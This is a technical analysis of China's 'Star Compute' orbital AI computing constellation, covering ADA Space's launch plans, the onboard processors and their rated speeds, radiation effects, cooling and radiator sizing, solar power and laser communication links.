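Zhejiang Lab sets the technical direction and lets companies and universities build and fly their own satellites within the network. Wang Jian argues that there is no hurry to decide what the network is for, since nobody foresaw washing machines when electricity was new. ADA Space wants to sell computing to AI models and to hundreds of millions of robots and other AI agents. As a public institute, Zhejiang Lab can wait for uses to appear, but ADA Space loses money every year and needs paying customers much sooner.

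### The plan for 2,800 satellites

ADA Space plans 2,400 inference and 400 training satellites for Star Compute. It expects to have about 1,000 of them in orbit and in commercial use before 2030, more than 95 per cent for inference. It also plans to have tested a very large training satellite by then. The remaining satellites are due before 2035, according to 温 (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用*.

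Going from 20 satellites to 1,000 by the end of 2029 means launching 980 in about 37 months, which is roughly 320 a year, or eight every nine days. The remaining 1,800 would require 360 a year from 2030 to 2034. If "before 2030" means by the end of 2030, reaching 1,000 would take about 240 a year.

ADA Space has launched 20 Star Compute satellites in almost 19 months, or about 13 a year. It would have to launch them about 25 times faster from now on. The Lijian-1, one of China's busiest commercial rockets, had put a total of 110 satellites into orbit by July 2026, according to 上观新闻. Star Compute would need nearly three times that many launched every year.

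These rates also leave out replacements. Small satellites in low orbits often have a design life of about five years. If ADA Space's satellites last that long, the first 1,000 will have stopped working, or be close to it, by the end of 2034. To have all 2,800 in service then, the company would have to launch about 560 a year from 2030.

Launch costs are probably a bigger obstacle than factory capacity. 上观新闻 puts the capacity of Shanghai's space industry alone at 800 commercial satellites and 60 rockets a year, although ADA Space would have to compete with other buyers for it. Li Chao, now chief engineer of the Three-Body network, called launch costs the most practical difficulty in his interview with 光明日报. China's reusable rockets should lower these costs, but they are still moving from demonstrations to engineering trials.

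The satellites themselves are expensive too. At the average price in ADA Space's order book, 980 would cost 32 billion yuan, or more than 10 billion a year until the end of 2029. That annual cost is about 15 times the company's revenue in 2025.

The targets for computing power are even more ambitious than the number of satellites. 温 puts them on the order of 100,000 P for inference and 1,000,000 P for training, but does not specify the number format. Divided equally, that is about 42 P for each inference satellite and 2,500 P for each training satellite. The inference figure is close to the 32 PFLOPS that ADA Space gives for its fastest Group 02 satellite. The training figure is nearly 80 times that satellite's, and ADA Space has not yet flown anything close to it. If both targets use the same unit, the 400 training satellites would provide about nine-tenths of the network's computing power.

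The Three-Body plan is far more modest in this respect. Its 1,000 satellites would provide 1,000 POPS in total, an average of 1 POPS each, which is only slightly more than the best satellite of Group 01 already offers. Part of Zhejiang Lab's goal is that, around 2032, one of its satellites should pass over any place on Earth every three minutes.

The Star Compute plan is therefore best understood as an ambition. The 2030 target is the useful one to watch, because meeting it would require the company to be launching hundreds of satellites a year by 2028 at the latest.

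### Group 03

ADA Space completed five more satellites at its Taizhou base on 13 November 2026 and said it would launch them soon. They belong to Group 03 and are supposed to form a network with the first two groups, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026). Neither that article nor IT之家 mentions what computers the new satellites carry or whether Group 03 will have more than five satellites.

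No report of the five satellites' launch had appeared by early December. This does not indicate a delay, because the Group 02 satellites launched six weeks after their send-off ceremony, and six weeks after 13 November is late December. If all five reach orbit, Star Compute will have 25 satellites.

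## What processors do they carry, and how much computing do they add?

The eight satellites raised Star Compute's rated computing power from about 5 POPS to about 50, and one of them provides 32 of the 45 POPS added. ADA Space has not disclosed what chips that satellite carries, but a different company built six smaller computers in the group and published their speed.

### How the 50 POPS divides up

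智通财经 reported about 50 POPS for the programme and 32 PFLOPS (FP8) for one satellite. Subtracting that satellite's 32 and Group 01's 5 from the total leaves 13 for the other seven satellites, or a little under 2 each. This is only an estimate, because the units differ and the figures are rounded. For example, *总算力规模达近50POPS！ 全球在轨最大算力星座在中国* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the total as "nearly" 50.

The estimate agrees well with figures from Dongfang Tiansuan (东方天算), a Shanghai company that built computers for six of the eight satellites. Each has a peak speed of about 2 PFLOPS and 16 terabytes of storage, according to 上海科技's *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026), an article supplied by the company itself. The parts then add up to 49:

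| Part of Star Compute | Satellites | Rated computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Group 01 | 12 | About 5 POPS |
| The large Group 02 satellite | 1 | 32 PFLOPS (FP8) |
| Satellites with a Dongfang Tiansuan computer | 6 | About 12 PFLOPS (number format not stated) |
| The remaining Group 02 satellite | 1 | Unknown, probably 1 or less |

The table assumes that the large satellite is not one of the six with a Dongfang Tiansuan computer. If it is, the other five provide about 10 PFLOPS, which leaves up to 3 PFLOPS for the two satellites without one.

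ADA Space probably reached its total by adding up the figures on the specification sheets, regardless of the number format each one used. If Dongfang Tiansuan's 2 PFLOPS is a speed on 4-bit numbers, its computers would typically run at half that in FP8, and the programme's total would be nearer 43P. 都市快报 reported 50P for the two groups on 17 October, three days after launch and before the CAICT tests, so the total almost certainly comes from specifications and not from measurements in orbit. It does not include Group 03, which had not launched yet.

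Almost two-thirds of Star Compute's rated computing power is therefore on one satellite. If that satellite failed, the total would fall from about 50 POPS to 18.

Dongfang Tiansuan designed its computers for inference. The six have 96 terabytes of storage between them, more than three times Group 01's total. 第一财经's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026) describes the computers in almost the same words as the company, so it adds little independent confirmation.

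StarEra-44, "Eastern Sky Computing", is named after the company Dongfang Tiansuan, which counts it as the test satellite for its own network, the Pearl constellation (明珠星座). StarEra-44 is therefore probably not one of the two satellites Yusuan Xinghe claims.

### The Libra satellites

Libra (天秤座) is ADA Space's name for its high-performance satellites. According to Taibo Network, the company presented the first type, the Libra 10, together with Group 02 in October 2025 and gave its speed as more than 10 POPS. The 32-PFLOPS satellite is a later type, which Jiemian News (界面新闻) calls the Libra 32P.

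Group 02 probably includes no Libra 10. The subtraction alone leaves room for one, since 13 is more than 10, but adding it to the Libra 32P, Group 01 and the Dongfang Tiansuan computers would bring the programme to at least 55 POPS. That exceeds the total, even if both Libras were aboard the six satellites with those computers. Group 02 can't include a second Libra 32P either, because two alone would exceed the total.

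ADA Space seems to have changed its plans after the 2025 presentation. Taibo Network doesn't mention how many Libra 10s ADA Space intended to launch, but eight would have provided more than 80 POPS, nearly twice what Group 02 has. In May 2026 the company still expected its satellites launched that year to carry its seventh-generation AI computers, with at least 10 POPS each. The Libra 32P has more than three times that speed, and the Dongfang Tiansuan computers have about a fifth of it.

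### Who made the chips?

ADA Space has not published the maker, model, number or memory of the Libra 32P's processors. Its launch announcement, as reported by 凤凰网, mentions only "high-performance computing payloads". Dongfang Tiansuan does not name the chips in its computers either.

It is not known whether the chips are Chinese or American. Dongfang Tiansuan plans to test "domestic computing payloads" on future satellites, which may mean that the current satellites use foreign chips, or only that it will keep using Chinese ones. 宋 describes Star Compute's goal as space computing that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控). In China this phrase usually implies not relying on foreign suppliers, but here it describes an aim of the programme, not the parts on board.

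Other Chinese satellite builders have been more open about their chips. The builders of the Three-Body satellite Jitianxing A-04 named MetaX as the maker of its graphics processor, and one of their executives called the flight a key step for China's AI hardware industry, according to 浙江在线. If ADA Space's much faster computer used a Chinese chip, the company would have had the same reason to advertise it, though the supplier might want to avoid the attention of US sanctions officials. If the chips are American, ADA Space has an obvious reason not to say so, because Nvidia has needed a US licence to sell its H100 processor to China since 2022.

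The speeds of ADA Space's earlier computers offer another clue. The company lists seven generations:

| Generation | Rated computing power |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5 TOPS |
| 2 | More than 7 TOPS |
| 3 | More than 21 TOPS |
| 4 | 248 TOPS |
| 5 | 744 TOPS |
| 6 | 2 POPS |
| 7 | At least 10 POPS |

Several of these speeds match those of Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and industrial machines. Nvidia rates the Jetson Xavier NX at 21 TOPS and the Jetson AGX Orin Industrial at 248. Three Orin Industrial modules would provide exactly 744 TOPS, the top speed of a Group 01 satellite. The Jetson Thor reaches about 2 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, the same speed as the sixth generation and the Dongfang Tiansuan computers.

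The figures 248 and 744 are unusual enough that their match with Nvidia's makes Nvidia hardware a reasonable guess for Group 01. The 2 PFLOPS match is much weaker evidence, because 2 is a round number and Huawei gives the same 4-bit speed for its Ascend 950 chip. We can't tell from either match which processors are inside the Libra 32P, which is far more powerful than any Jetson.

### Comparison with an Nvidia server

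The closest well-known equivalent on the ground is the Nvidia DGX H100, a server with eight H100 processors. Its datasheet gives the same FP8 rating as the Libra 32P and a maximum power use of 10.2 kilowatts, close to the 10-kilowatt class of the satellite's cooling system.

| | Libra 32P | Nvidia DGX H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed in FP8 | 32 PFLOPS | 32 PFLOPS, with sparsity |
| Power | Not disclosed; cooling of the 10-kilowatt class | Up to 10.2 kilowatts |
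| Processors | Not disclosed | Eight H100s |
| Processor memory | Not disclosed | 640 gigabytes |

Nvidia's 32 PFLOPS rating for the DGX H100 depends on *sparsity*, a method in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and the chip skips them. Without sparsity, the rating is about 16 PFLOPS. The higher rating applies only to models that developers have prepared this way, and most have not been. ADA Space hasn't said whether its own figure also depends on sparsity.

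If the figure does not assume sparsity, the Libra 32P would be about twice as fast as the Nvidia server. With a similar power supply, it would also have to be about twice as efficient, which would require newer chips than the H100. If the figure does assume sparsity, chips of the H100's generation would be enough. The comparison is rough because it relies on the cooling system's capacity rather than a measurement of the computer's power use.

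The resemblance is not enough to identify the chips, because many combinations can reach 32 PFLOPS. These include eight H100s with sparsity, 16 H100s without it, or 32 Ascend 950s, which Huawei rates at 1 PFLOPS each in FP8. Even an exact match with the H100's FP8 rating would not rule out Nvidia's H200, which has the same rating.

An H100 can at least work in orbit. 樊 and 邓 report in *国内计算技术权威专家接受《环球时报》专访* that an American satellite carried one, with 80 gigabytes of memory, in late 2025. Weight would not necessarily rule out carrying several. A complete DGX H100 weighs about 130 kilograms, well under the 500 that ADA Space's factories can handle, and much of that is the case, fans and power supplies, which a satellite builder would replace.

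The Libra 32P's work also gives a rough idea of its memory. ADA Space reports that the satellite has trained Qwen3-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 32 billion weights. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, full-parameter training takes 512 gigabytes, plus working space. The DGX H100 would have just enough memory. But engineers can reduce the requirement by storing some values in fewer bits or moving them to slower memory, so the satellite could have done it with less.

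### Why the usable speed is lower

Real workloads never reach the rated 32 PFLOPS, and memory is often the main reason. To produce each token of text, the processors running a language model must read all its weights from memory. Qwen3-32B's weights take up about 32 gigabytes in FP8. The eight H100s in a DGX can together read about 27 terabytes per second, so they can read the full set of weights roughly 840 times a second and could produce at most about 840 tokens a second for a single user. At 64 billion operations per token, that is 54 trillion operations a second, or less than 0.2 per cent of 32 PFLOPS.

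Operators on the ground avoid much of this waste by answering many users at once, so the processors fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. A satellite can do the same only if it has many requests waiting, so the Libra 32P will come much closer to its rating when it trains a model or processes a large stored batch of images than when it answers one robot's question.

Training wastes less of the chips' capacity because the computer processes thousands of tokens together, but chips still lose time waiting for each other. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, it sustained about 38 to 43 per cent of the chips' rated speed without sparsity. A single machine with eight chips might do better because it has less communication to coordinate.

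A chip's rated speed also depends on numerical precision. Meta used 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's rating is half its FP8 rating. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, have trained large models mostly in FP8, but this takes more care because small corrections can get lost in rounding. ADA Space has not said which format it used.

The following example applies these reductions to a satellite with the same hardware as a DGX H100. It is not an estimate for the Libra 32P, whose hardware is unknown.

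| Step | Speed in PFLOPS |
|---|---|
| FP8 rating with sparsity | 32 |
| Without sparsity | 16 |
| With 16-bit numbers | 8 |
| At 40 per cent of the rated speed | 3.2 |
| Averaged over an orbit with 45.5 minutes of computing | 1.5 |

The last step uses the length of the training run that CAICT confirmed, about 48 per cent of an orbit. That share may be too low, because the satellites have almost continuous sunlight for most of the year and ADA Space says the cooling system can support continuous operation. However, no published test shows the large computer running for a whole orbit.

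The published CAICT results don't include a sustained speed. ADA Space could easily provide one by publishing how many tokens it processed during the training run. Training takes roughly 192 billion operations per token, so multiplying that figure by the number of tokens and dividing by the running time would give the speed the satellite reached.

### Radiation

Computers in orbit must also withstand fast protons, electrons and heavier atomic nuclei. Near the poles, the Earth's magnetic field shields Group 02 less from solar and deep-space particles. The satellites also cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the inner radiation belt comes unusually close to the Earth.

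These particles affect chips in three main ways:

- **Bit flips.** A particle leaves a trail of electric charge that turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The chip is undamaged, but the data is wrong.
- **Latch-up.** The charge switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground. A large current flows until the power is cut, and it can destroy the chip.
- **Cumulative dose.** Charge builds up in the chip's insulating layers over months and years. Transistors leak more current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually fail.

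The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In a common 16-bit format, changing the last bit of a weight alters it by less than 1 per cent, which will hardly affect a model with billions of weights. Changing the top bit of the exponent can turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits and ruin every answer that uses it. During inference, the operator can fix this by loading a clean copy of the model. During training, the computer uses the wrong value to calculate its next corrections, so the error can spread to other weights.

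Engineers usually combine several protections against radiation. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, typically eight for every 64, so it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Circuits that monitor the current can cut the power when latch-up begins. Metal shielding stops most electrons and slower protons, but the fastest particles pass through any thickness a satellite can reasonably carry. Spare processors can replace failed ones, and for critical tasks three processors can do the same calculation so the system can use the answer that at least two of them agree on.

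Training also needs checkpoints, saved copies of the model from which the computer can restart after a fault. With a standard training method, a full checkpoint of a model with 32 billion weights is about 380 gigabytes. Saving it at five gigabytes a second takes more than a minute, so frequent checkpoints would take a noticeable part of a 45-minute run.

Software protection has already worked in orbit. Spaceborne Computer-2, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent to the International Space Station in 2021, uses software to protect its inexpensive hardware, and can save data after a fault and resume its tasks. It completed all its planned tests, according to *美国星载边缘探索计算机 Spaceborne Computer-2 太空应用概况及启发* (李 and 曹, 2024). But the station flies lower than Group 02, never passes over the poles, and has walls that provide extra shielding, so this is only partial evidence that software protection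 would work on an unmanned satellite.

In November 2025, Google researchers reported that they had tested the radiation tolerance of a Trillium TPU, a processor for AI data centres, by exposing it to a proton beam. The fast memory next to the processor was the most sensitive part, and began to behave irregularly after a dose of 2,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. The researchers expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rad over five years in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 kilometres. They found no permanent failure from cumulative dose up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they tested. They considered occasional errors probably acceptable for inference, but said the effect on training needed further study.

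These results suggest that a commercial AI chip can survive for years in an orbit like Group 02's, which is somewhat lower. They do not show that the Libra 32P's chips will, because different designs can react very differently, especially to latch-up.

ADA Space says it designs its satellites to resist radiation and includes redundancy, but gives no details of shielding, spare processors, error-correcting memory or checkpoints. Dongfang Tiansuan lists operational monitoring and recovery from faults among the features of its six computers. Recovery could include restarting a computer after latch-up or reloading a damaged model, but the company doesn't describe what the system does.

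The training run is too short to show how often faults occur in orbit. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. Eight chips running for 45 minutes total only six chip-hours. Even if faults were 1,000 times as common in orbit, a run of that length would have almost a 90% chance of finishing without one.

Cumulative damage would not have appeared yet either. At the rate Google expects, a shielded chip would have absorbed about 17 rad in the six weeks between the launch and ADA Space's disclosure of the tests. That is less than 1 per cent of the dose at which the Trillium's memory began to behave abnormally.

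## How are the onboard computers powered and cooled?

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A machine with the Libra 32P's rating probably produces several kilowatts of it, and perhaps 10. Data centres on the ground remove heat with moving air or water. There is almost no air in orbit, so a satellite can only lose heat by radiating it into space as infrared light, which takes a large surface. Generating 10 kilowatts of electricity takes an even larger area of solar panels.

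Space is cold, but its vacuum insulates a satellite like a thermos flask. *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (杨, 2026) reports that at the April 2026 conference on space computing, CAICT presented the cold background of space as an advantage, while several experts listed heat removal among the problems that still lack a satisfactory answer. These views are compatible because deep space radiates almost no heat to a satellite, but how fast the satellite cools still depends on its own temperature and surface area.

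### From the chip to the radiator

ADA Space has not named the coolant in its 10-kilowatt-class loop or published a diagram, but such loops usually work in four steps:

1. The chip passes its heat to a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside.
2. A pump pushes coolant through the channels, where it warms up, and then through pipes to the radiator.
3. The coolant gives up its heat to the radiator panels, which are folded at launch and open in orbit.
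4. The panels radiate the heat into space, and the cooled liquid flows back to the cold plate.

Carrying away 10 kilowatts of heat takes about 0.24 kilograms of water per second, or 14 litres a minute, if the water warms by 10 degrees at the cold plate. In a *two-phase* loop, the coolant boils at the cold plate and condenses in the radiator. Boiling absorbs so much heat that 9 grams of ammonia per second would be enough. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering paper, says that two-phase loops are generally more complex and make faults harder to manage.

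The radiator is always cooler than the chip, because heat only flows from warm to cold. *Orbital Data Centers* gives the chip's temperature as the radiator's temperature plus the temperature drops across the chip's package, the cold plate, the cooling loop and the radiator itself. For example, if the chip may reach 358 kelvin (85 °C) and the four drops are 15, 10, 8 and 5 degrees, the radiator can reach 320 kelvin (47 °C). A hotter radiator could be much smaller, but it would make the chip hotter, and a hot chip wastes more power and may have to slow down.

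A cooling loop can remove enough heat overall and still leave parts of a processor too hot. *Space-CIM* (2026) simulated graphics processors with separate memory stacks and found that, when the radiator was small, they developed severe hot spots and the processors had to slow down to avoid damage. The comparison may favour the design the paper promotes, which computes inside the memory, but processors on the ground also normally slow down when hot. A satellite could therefore complete a long training run at well below its rated speed.

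Pump failures are dangerous because the hardware heats up quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a 25-kilogram computer module that produces 5 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling, it warms by 0.4 degrees per second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. A satellite is often out of contact with the ground for longer than that, so onboard circuits have to cut the power.

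Some engineers think satellite computers could be cooled without a pump. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) considers passive cooling plausible even for a 100-kilowatt satellite, provided that heat conducts easily from the chips to the radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips over thousands of panels that each collect sunlight and radiate heat. Neither idea suits a satellite with one powerful computer in its body, because the heat starts in a small space and has to cross a hinge to reach the radiator.

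### How large does the radiator have to be?

The heat that a surface radiates follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the heat the surface radiates to what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

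At 300 kelvin (27 °C), each square metre of surface radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 413 watts. Radiating 10 kilowatts therefore takes 24 square metres of surface, which a flat panel of 12 square metres provides because it radiates from both sides. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a panel only 20 degrees warmer needs about 9 square metres.

These figures are too low, because the radiator also absorbs heat. The Earth gives off about 240 watts per square metre of infrared light. At Group 02's height, a panel with its edge towards the Earth absorbs roughly 110 watts per square metre, counting both sides. If the panel also keeps its edge to the Sun, it absorbs little sunlight. If it faces the Sun and its coating absorbs a fifth of the sunlight, its area must be about 23 square metres at 300 kelvin instead of 14.

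*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* makes larger allowances, assuming that the rest of the spacecraft blocks 15 per cent of the radiator's view and that each square metre of surface absorbs 150 watts. The last column of the table applies these assumptions to both sides of a 10-kilowatt panel.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area with no absorbed heat | Panel edge-on to the Sun and Earth | Panel area with the larger allowances |
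|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 12 m² | 14 m² | 25 m² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 9 m² | 10 m² | 16 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 7 m² | 7 m² | 10 m² |

A real design can need even more radiator area. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a water loop with radiators of about two by three metres, which each remove about 2 kilowatts of heat and keep the electronics at about 80 °C. Removing 10 kilowatts would take five of these radiators, or about 30 square metres.

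SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini is weak evidence that small radiators can handle 40 kilowatts continuously. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes that the satellite has to radiate that much heat at 370 kelvin, which would take 19 square metres of two-sided panel. In pictures, its radiators look two to three times smaller. The paper suggests that the solar panels may be less efficient than assumed, or that batteries store part of the power in sunlight. In both cases, the satellite would produce less heat than the paper assumes.

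ADA Space has not published the area of its "very large" radiators, but 10 to 30 square metres would be reasonable for a continuous load of 10 kilowatts. Larger radiators are in development in China. On 30 October 2026, a Beijing innovation centre for space computing listed among its ten achievements of the year a flexible radiator of the hundred-square-metre class with a pumped two-phase loop (金融界's *太空算力2026年度十大成果发布 涵盖激光通信、抗辐照芯片等* (2026)). If it has 100 square metres of panel radiating from both sides, it could remove roughly 70 kilowatts at 300 kelvin. 金融界 does not name the radiator's builder or report a test in orbit.

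A radiator this large can also get too cold. With the computer off, a panel warmed only by the Earth would settle at about −90 °C, which is cold enough to freeze water and even ammonia, which freezes at −78 °C. The operator therefore has to heat the loop, make the coolant bypass the radiator, or use a liquid with a lower freezing point.

### Sunlight and shadow

The solar panels and batteries a satellite needs depend on how long it spends in the Earth's shadow. If the Sun lies in the plane of the orbit, a satellite at Group 02's altitude has about 59 minutes of sunlight and 36 minutes of shadow per orbit.

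The eight satellites avoid most of this shadow because they fly in a dawn-dusk orbit. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* describes such orbits as free of shadow all year, but this is true only above about 1,400 kilometres. Group 02 flies much lower and passes through the shadow during about three months of the year, when the tilt of the Earth's axis brings the Sun closest to the plane of the orbit.

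The shadow season probably runs from early November to early February. This assumes that the rocket flew south, as rockets from Jiuquan usually do for such orbits, and that the satellites cross the equator at about six o'clock local time. (If the rocket flew north, the season would fall between May and August.) The shadow is longest at the December solstice, when it lasts about 22 minutes per orbit. Even then, a satellite has 73 minutes of unbroken sunlight, so the 45-minute training run that CAICT confirmed could have taken place without battery power.

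### How much solar panel and battery does 10 kilowatts need?

Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. A solar cell that is 19.5 per cent efficient turns this into 265 watts, so generating 10 kilowatts takes 38 square metres of cells. The more expensive cells common on large satellites are about 30 per cent efficient and need 24 square metres.

To keep computing in the Earth's shadow, the satellite needs a battery and extra solar panels to charge it. At the solstice, running at 10 kilowatts through 22 minutes of shadow uses 3.7 kilowatt-hours. If a tenth of the charging energy is lost, the panels must supply about 3.4 kilowatts more throughout the sunlit part of the orbit. Engineers avoid draining a satellite's battery fully because deep discharges wear it out. The table assumes that they use 30 per cent of its capacity.

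| | Dawn-dusk orbit, most of the year | Dawn-dusk orbit, December solstice | Sun in the plane of the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow per trip | None | 22 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Power needed from the panels | 10 kW | 13.4 kW | 16.7 kW |
| Panel area, 19.5% cells | 38 m² | 50 m² | 63 m² |
| Panel area, 30% cells | 24 m² | 33 m² | 41 m² |
| Battery capacity | None for shadow | 12 kWh | 20 kWh |

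These are minimum areas for the computer alone, with no allowance for gaps between the cells or losses from heat and ageing. ADA Space could avoid the extra panels and most of the battery by pausing the computer while the satellite is in Earth's shadow.

A 10-kilowatt satellite would be heavy, but it could stay within the 500-kilogram limit of ADA Space's factories. At a typical 100 watts per kilogram, 13.4 kilowatts of solar panels weigh 134 kilograms. A 12-kilowatt-hour battery weighs about 80 kilograms, and 14 square metres of radiator weigh another 70 at the five kilograms per square metre that *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* assumes. The total is 284 kilograms, which leaves a little over 200 for the computer and everything else.

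*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) explains that heat removal also depends on where the radiator points and what blocks its view, such as solar panels and antennas. The dawn-dusk orbit helps because it keeps the Sun roughly to one side of the satellite's path. The solar panels can therefore face sideways, with the radiators at right angles to them. This arrangement works least well during the shadow season, when the Sun is up to 31 degrees from its ideal position and shines partly on the radiators.

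### Which satellites can supply 10 kilowatts?

At most two of the eight satellites seem able to run a 10-kilowatt computer continuously. The Shanghai company Xinghan Juneng (星瀚聚能) supplied the solar panels for the other six, which each have just over four square metres of flexible silicon cells, according to 新京报's *6颗算力卫星发射升空 星瀚聚能太阳翼电池阵批量交付入轨* (2026). The company says this generation of cells is 19.5 per cent efficient, so each of the six satellites gets about 1.1 kilowatts in full sunlight, before losses.

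These are probably the same six satellites that carry Dongfang Tiansuan's computers, although neither supplier has named all of its satellites. A kilowatt would be ample for those computers, since Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which has a similar nominal speed, uses at most 130 watts. The six satellites would not need a 10-kilowatt cooling system, though ADA Space could have installed one as an experiment.

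One of the remaining two satellites is presumably the Libra 32P. ADA Space has not published the area or output of the Libra 32P's solar panels. If the panels use the same silicon cells as those on the other six satellites, they would need at least nine times the area to supply 10 kilowatts.

The training run doesn't settle the question either, because batteries can supply a large load for a short time. Running at 10 kilowatts for 45.5 minutes uses 7.6 kilowatt-hours. A satellite with only 1.1 kilowatts of solar power could in principle draw this from a large battery, then spend more than six hours recharging it. More plausibly, the Libra 32P has much larger solar panels, but there is no published evidence of this.

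### What did CAICT confirm about the cooling?

CAICT confirmed that the liquid loop and deployable radiators work normally in orbit and can cool a 10-kilowatt-class payload running continuously, according to 智通财经. CAICT could have established this cooling capacity by running the computer at 10 kilowatts until temperatures settled, or by calculating it from a test at lower power.

Such a calculation would be reasonable for the radiator, which follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law closely. For example, a 14-square-metre panel that settles at 238 kelvin under a 3-kilowatt load should settle at about 300 kelvin under 10 kilowatts. The calculation would be less reliable for the cold plate and the chips, because the temperature drops between chip and radiator grow with the load, and a hot spot or weak joint might only become a problem near full power.

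The published results don't give the heat load, temperature, flow rate or duration of the cooling test. 界面新闻 reports a major breakthrough in heat control but gives no thermal figures. It attributes the 45-minute training run to a Libra satellite, so that run is the best available evidence that the cooling system handled a real computing workload.

How well the run tested the radiators depends on how much power the computer used. At 10 kilowatts, it would have released 27 million joules, enough to heat 400 kilograms of aluminium by about 76 degrees. No satellite could safely store that much heat, so the radiators would have had to remove most of it. At 2 kilowatts, the same mass would have warmed by only 15 degrees, and the run would be little evidence of how well the radiators work.

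The length of the run is a smaller weakness. If the computer, coolant and radiator together weigh about 150 kilograms, they would be more than 90% of the way to their final temperature after 45 minutes at constant power. A run at a known 10 kilowatts would therefore be a good test of the system's capacity, but not of its durability, because pumps wear out, coolant can leak, and radiator coatings absorb more sunlight as they age.

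The 10 kilowatts is therefore a design rating that CAICT has endorsed, and there is no public proof that the satellite has carried such a load. ADA Space could provide it by publishing a few measurements from the coolant loop. The heat removed equals the coolant's flow rate times its heat capacity times the temperature difference across the cold plate. A graph of this over several complete orbits, including some in the shadow season, would show how large a load the satellite can power and cool continuously.

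## How do the satellites communicate with each other and with the ground?

ADA Space equipped Group 02 with laser terminals for sending data between satellites and to the ground, but it has published no results from them. There is more evidence from Group 01, in which Zhejiang Lab had linked six of the 12 satellites by February 2026. The Group 02 satellites almost certainly use radio as well. Nearly all satellites receive commands by radio, and eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) reports that the Three-Body network, which includes Group 01, uses both laser and microwave links.

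### How a laser link works

A laser terminal is a small telescope that sends out a beam of infrared light and collects the light coming from the terminal at the other end. Most of the difficulty is in the aiming, which engineers divide into acquisition, pointing and tracking, the terms used by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Key Technology and Prospect of Inter-satellite Laser Communication*. Designs differ, but a link typically starts like this:

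1. Each satellite calculates the other's position from their two orbits and turns its telescope in that direction. Small errors in its own position and orientation mean that the beam usually misses at first.
2. One terminal sweeps its beam in a spiral over the small patch of sky where the other satellite must be.
3. When the beam crosses the other terminal, a sensor there registers the direction of the light. That terminal turns towards it and sends a beam back, which ends the sweep.
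4. Both terminals now track each other's light. A small, fast mirror corrects the aim hundreds or thousands of times a second, mainly to cancel vibration from moving parts such as a coolant pump.
5. The sender varies the brightness or phase of the light billions of times a second to encode the data, and adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors.

The laser beam is narrow, spreading by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the width of the telescope. At a common laser wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a beam from a 10-centimetre telescope is about 15 metres wide after 1,000 kilometres. A radio beam with a one-centimetre wavelength, sent from a one-metre dish, would be about 10 kilometres wide at the same distance. Much more of the laser's power therefore reaches the receiver.

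Infrared light also has a frequency more than 6,000 times that of such a radio wave, which leaves room for far more data. According to 陆 (2026), in *我国完成星地激光通信最高速率地面无线实验验证*, limited radio spectrum usually restricts radio links to between one and 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). Lasers use none of that spectrum and could reach hundreds of gigabits, or even a terabit (1,000 gigabits), per second.

The narrow beam also makes the link hard to maintain. At 1,000 kilometres, an aiming error of a thousandth of a degree moves the beam by 17 metres, enough to miss the other satellite. The target also moves while the light is travelling, so the terminals have to aim ahead of it. If two satellites 1,000 kilometres apart cross at 10 kilometres per second, each has to aim almost 70 metres ahead of where the other appears to be. Aiming is easier between satellites that follow each other around the same orbit,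 because the distance and direction between them hardly change.

### Sending data to the ground

A laser beam to the ground also has to cross the atmosphere, where thick cloud scatters the light and blocks the link. Most satellite radio signals pass through cloud with little loss. Even in clear air, turbulence bends and breaks up the beam, so the signal flickers. An operator can build several ground stations in dry places, store the data until the sky clears, or switch to radio. 陆 describes combining laser and radio as the main way to send large amounts of satellite data to the ground.

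Chinese researchers have made progress on turbulence. In an experiment announced in June 2025, the Aerospace Information Research Institute in Beijing received data by laser from a Jilin-1 satellite with a 50-centimetre ground telescope. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Achieves Milestone in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2025) gives the speed as 10 gigabytes per second but later refers to the start of an era of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). The second figure is one-eighth of the first and is more likely to be correct.

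On 2 December 2026 the same institute announced that it had transmitted one terabit per second through strongly disturbed air at its Miyun station, without errors for on the order of an hour. But this test was entirely on the ground. The team still has to put a terminal on a satellite, and 陆 reports that no country has a mature design for satellite links at this speed. Neither experiment involved ADA Space's satellites.

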